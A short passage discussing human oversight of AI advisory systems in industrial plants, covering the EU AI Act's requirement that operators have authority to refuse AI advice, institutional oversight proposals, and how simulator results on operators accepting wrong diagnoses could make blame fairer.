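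*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Ben Green's proposal to replace human oversight of government algorithms with institutional oversight. The institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system, which would also need democratic review and approval. In a factory, the equivalent might be a safety committee that includes workers and can refuse to approve an AI assistant.

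The usual reply is that the operator should stay in the decision but needs real authority to refuse the AI's advice. Article 26 lists authority alongside competence and training. In a plant, operators would be able to reject advice and make the process safe without asking first, and nobody would penalise them if a reasonable refusal proved unnecessary. The company would have to accept some needless stoppages.

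Workers need the authority to reject a recommendation, but it only helps those who notice that something is wrong. The AutoCAMS students were free to reject any diagnosis, so more authority would not have helped those who missed the contradiction.

Simulator results could make decisions about blame fairer. If 18 of 30 qualified operators accept the same wrong diagnosis, the design makes that mistake likely, and punishing one operator who makes it on the job would leave the other 17 just as likely to make it. If only 1 in 30 accepts it, there is more reason to examine the operator's conduct and how many other alarms they were handling at the time.
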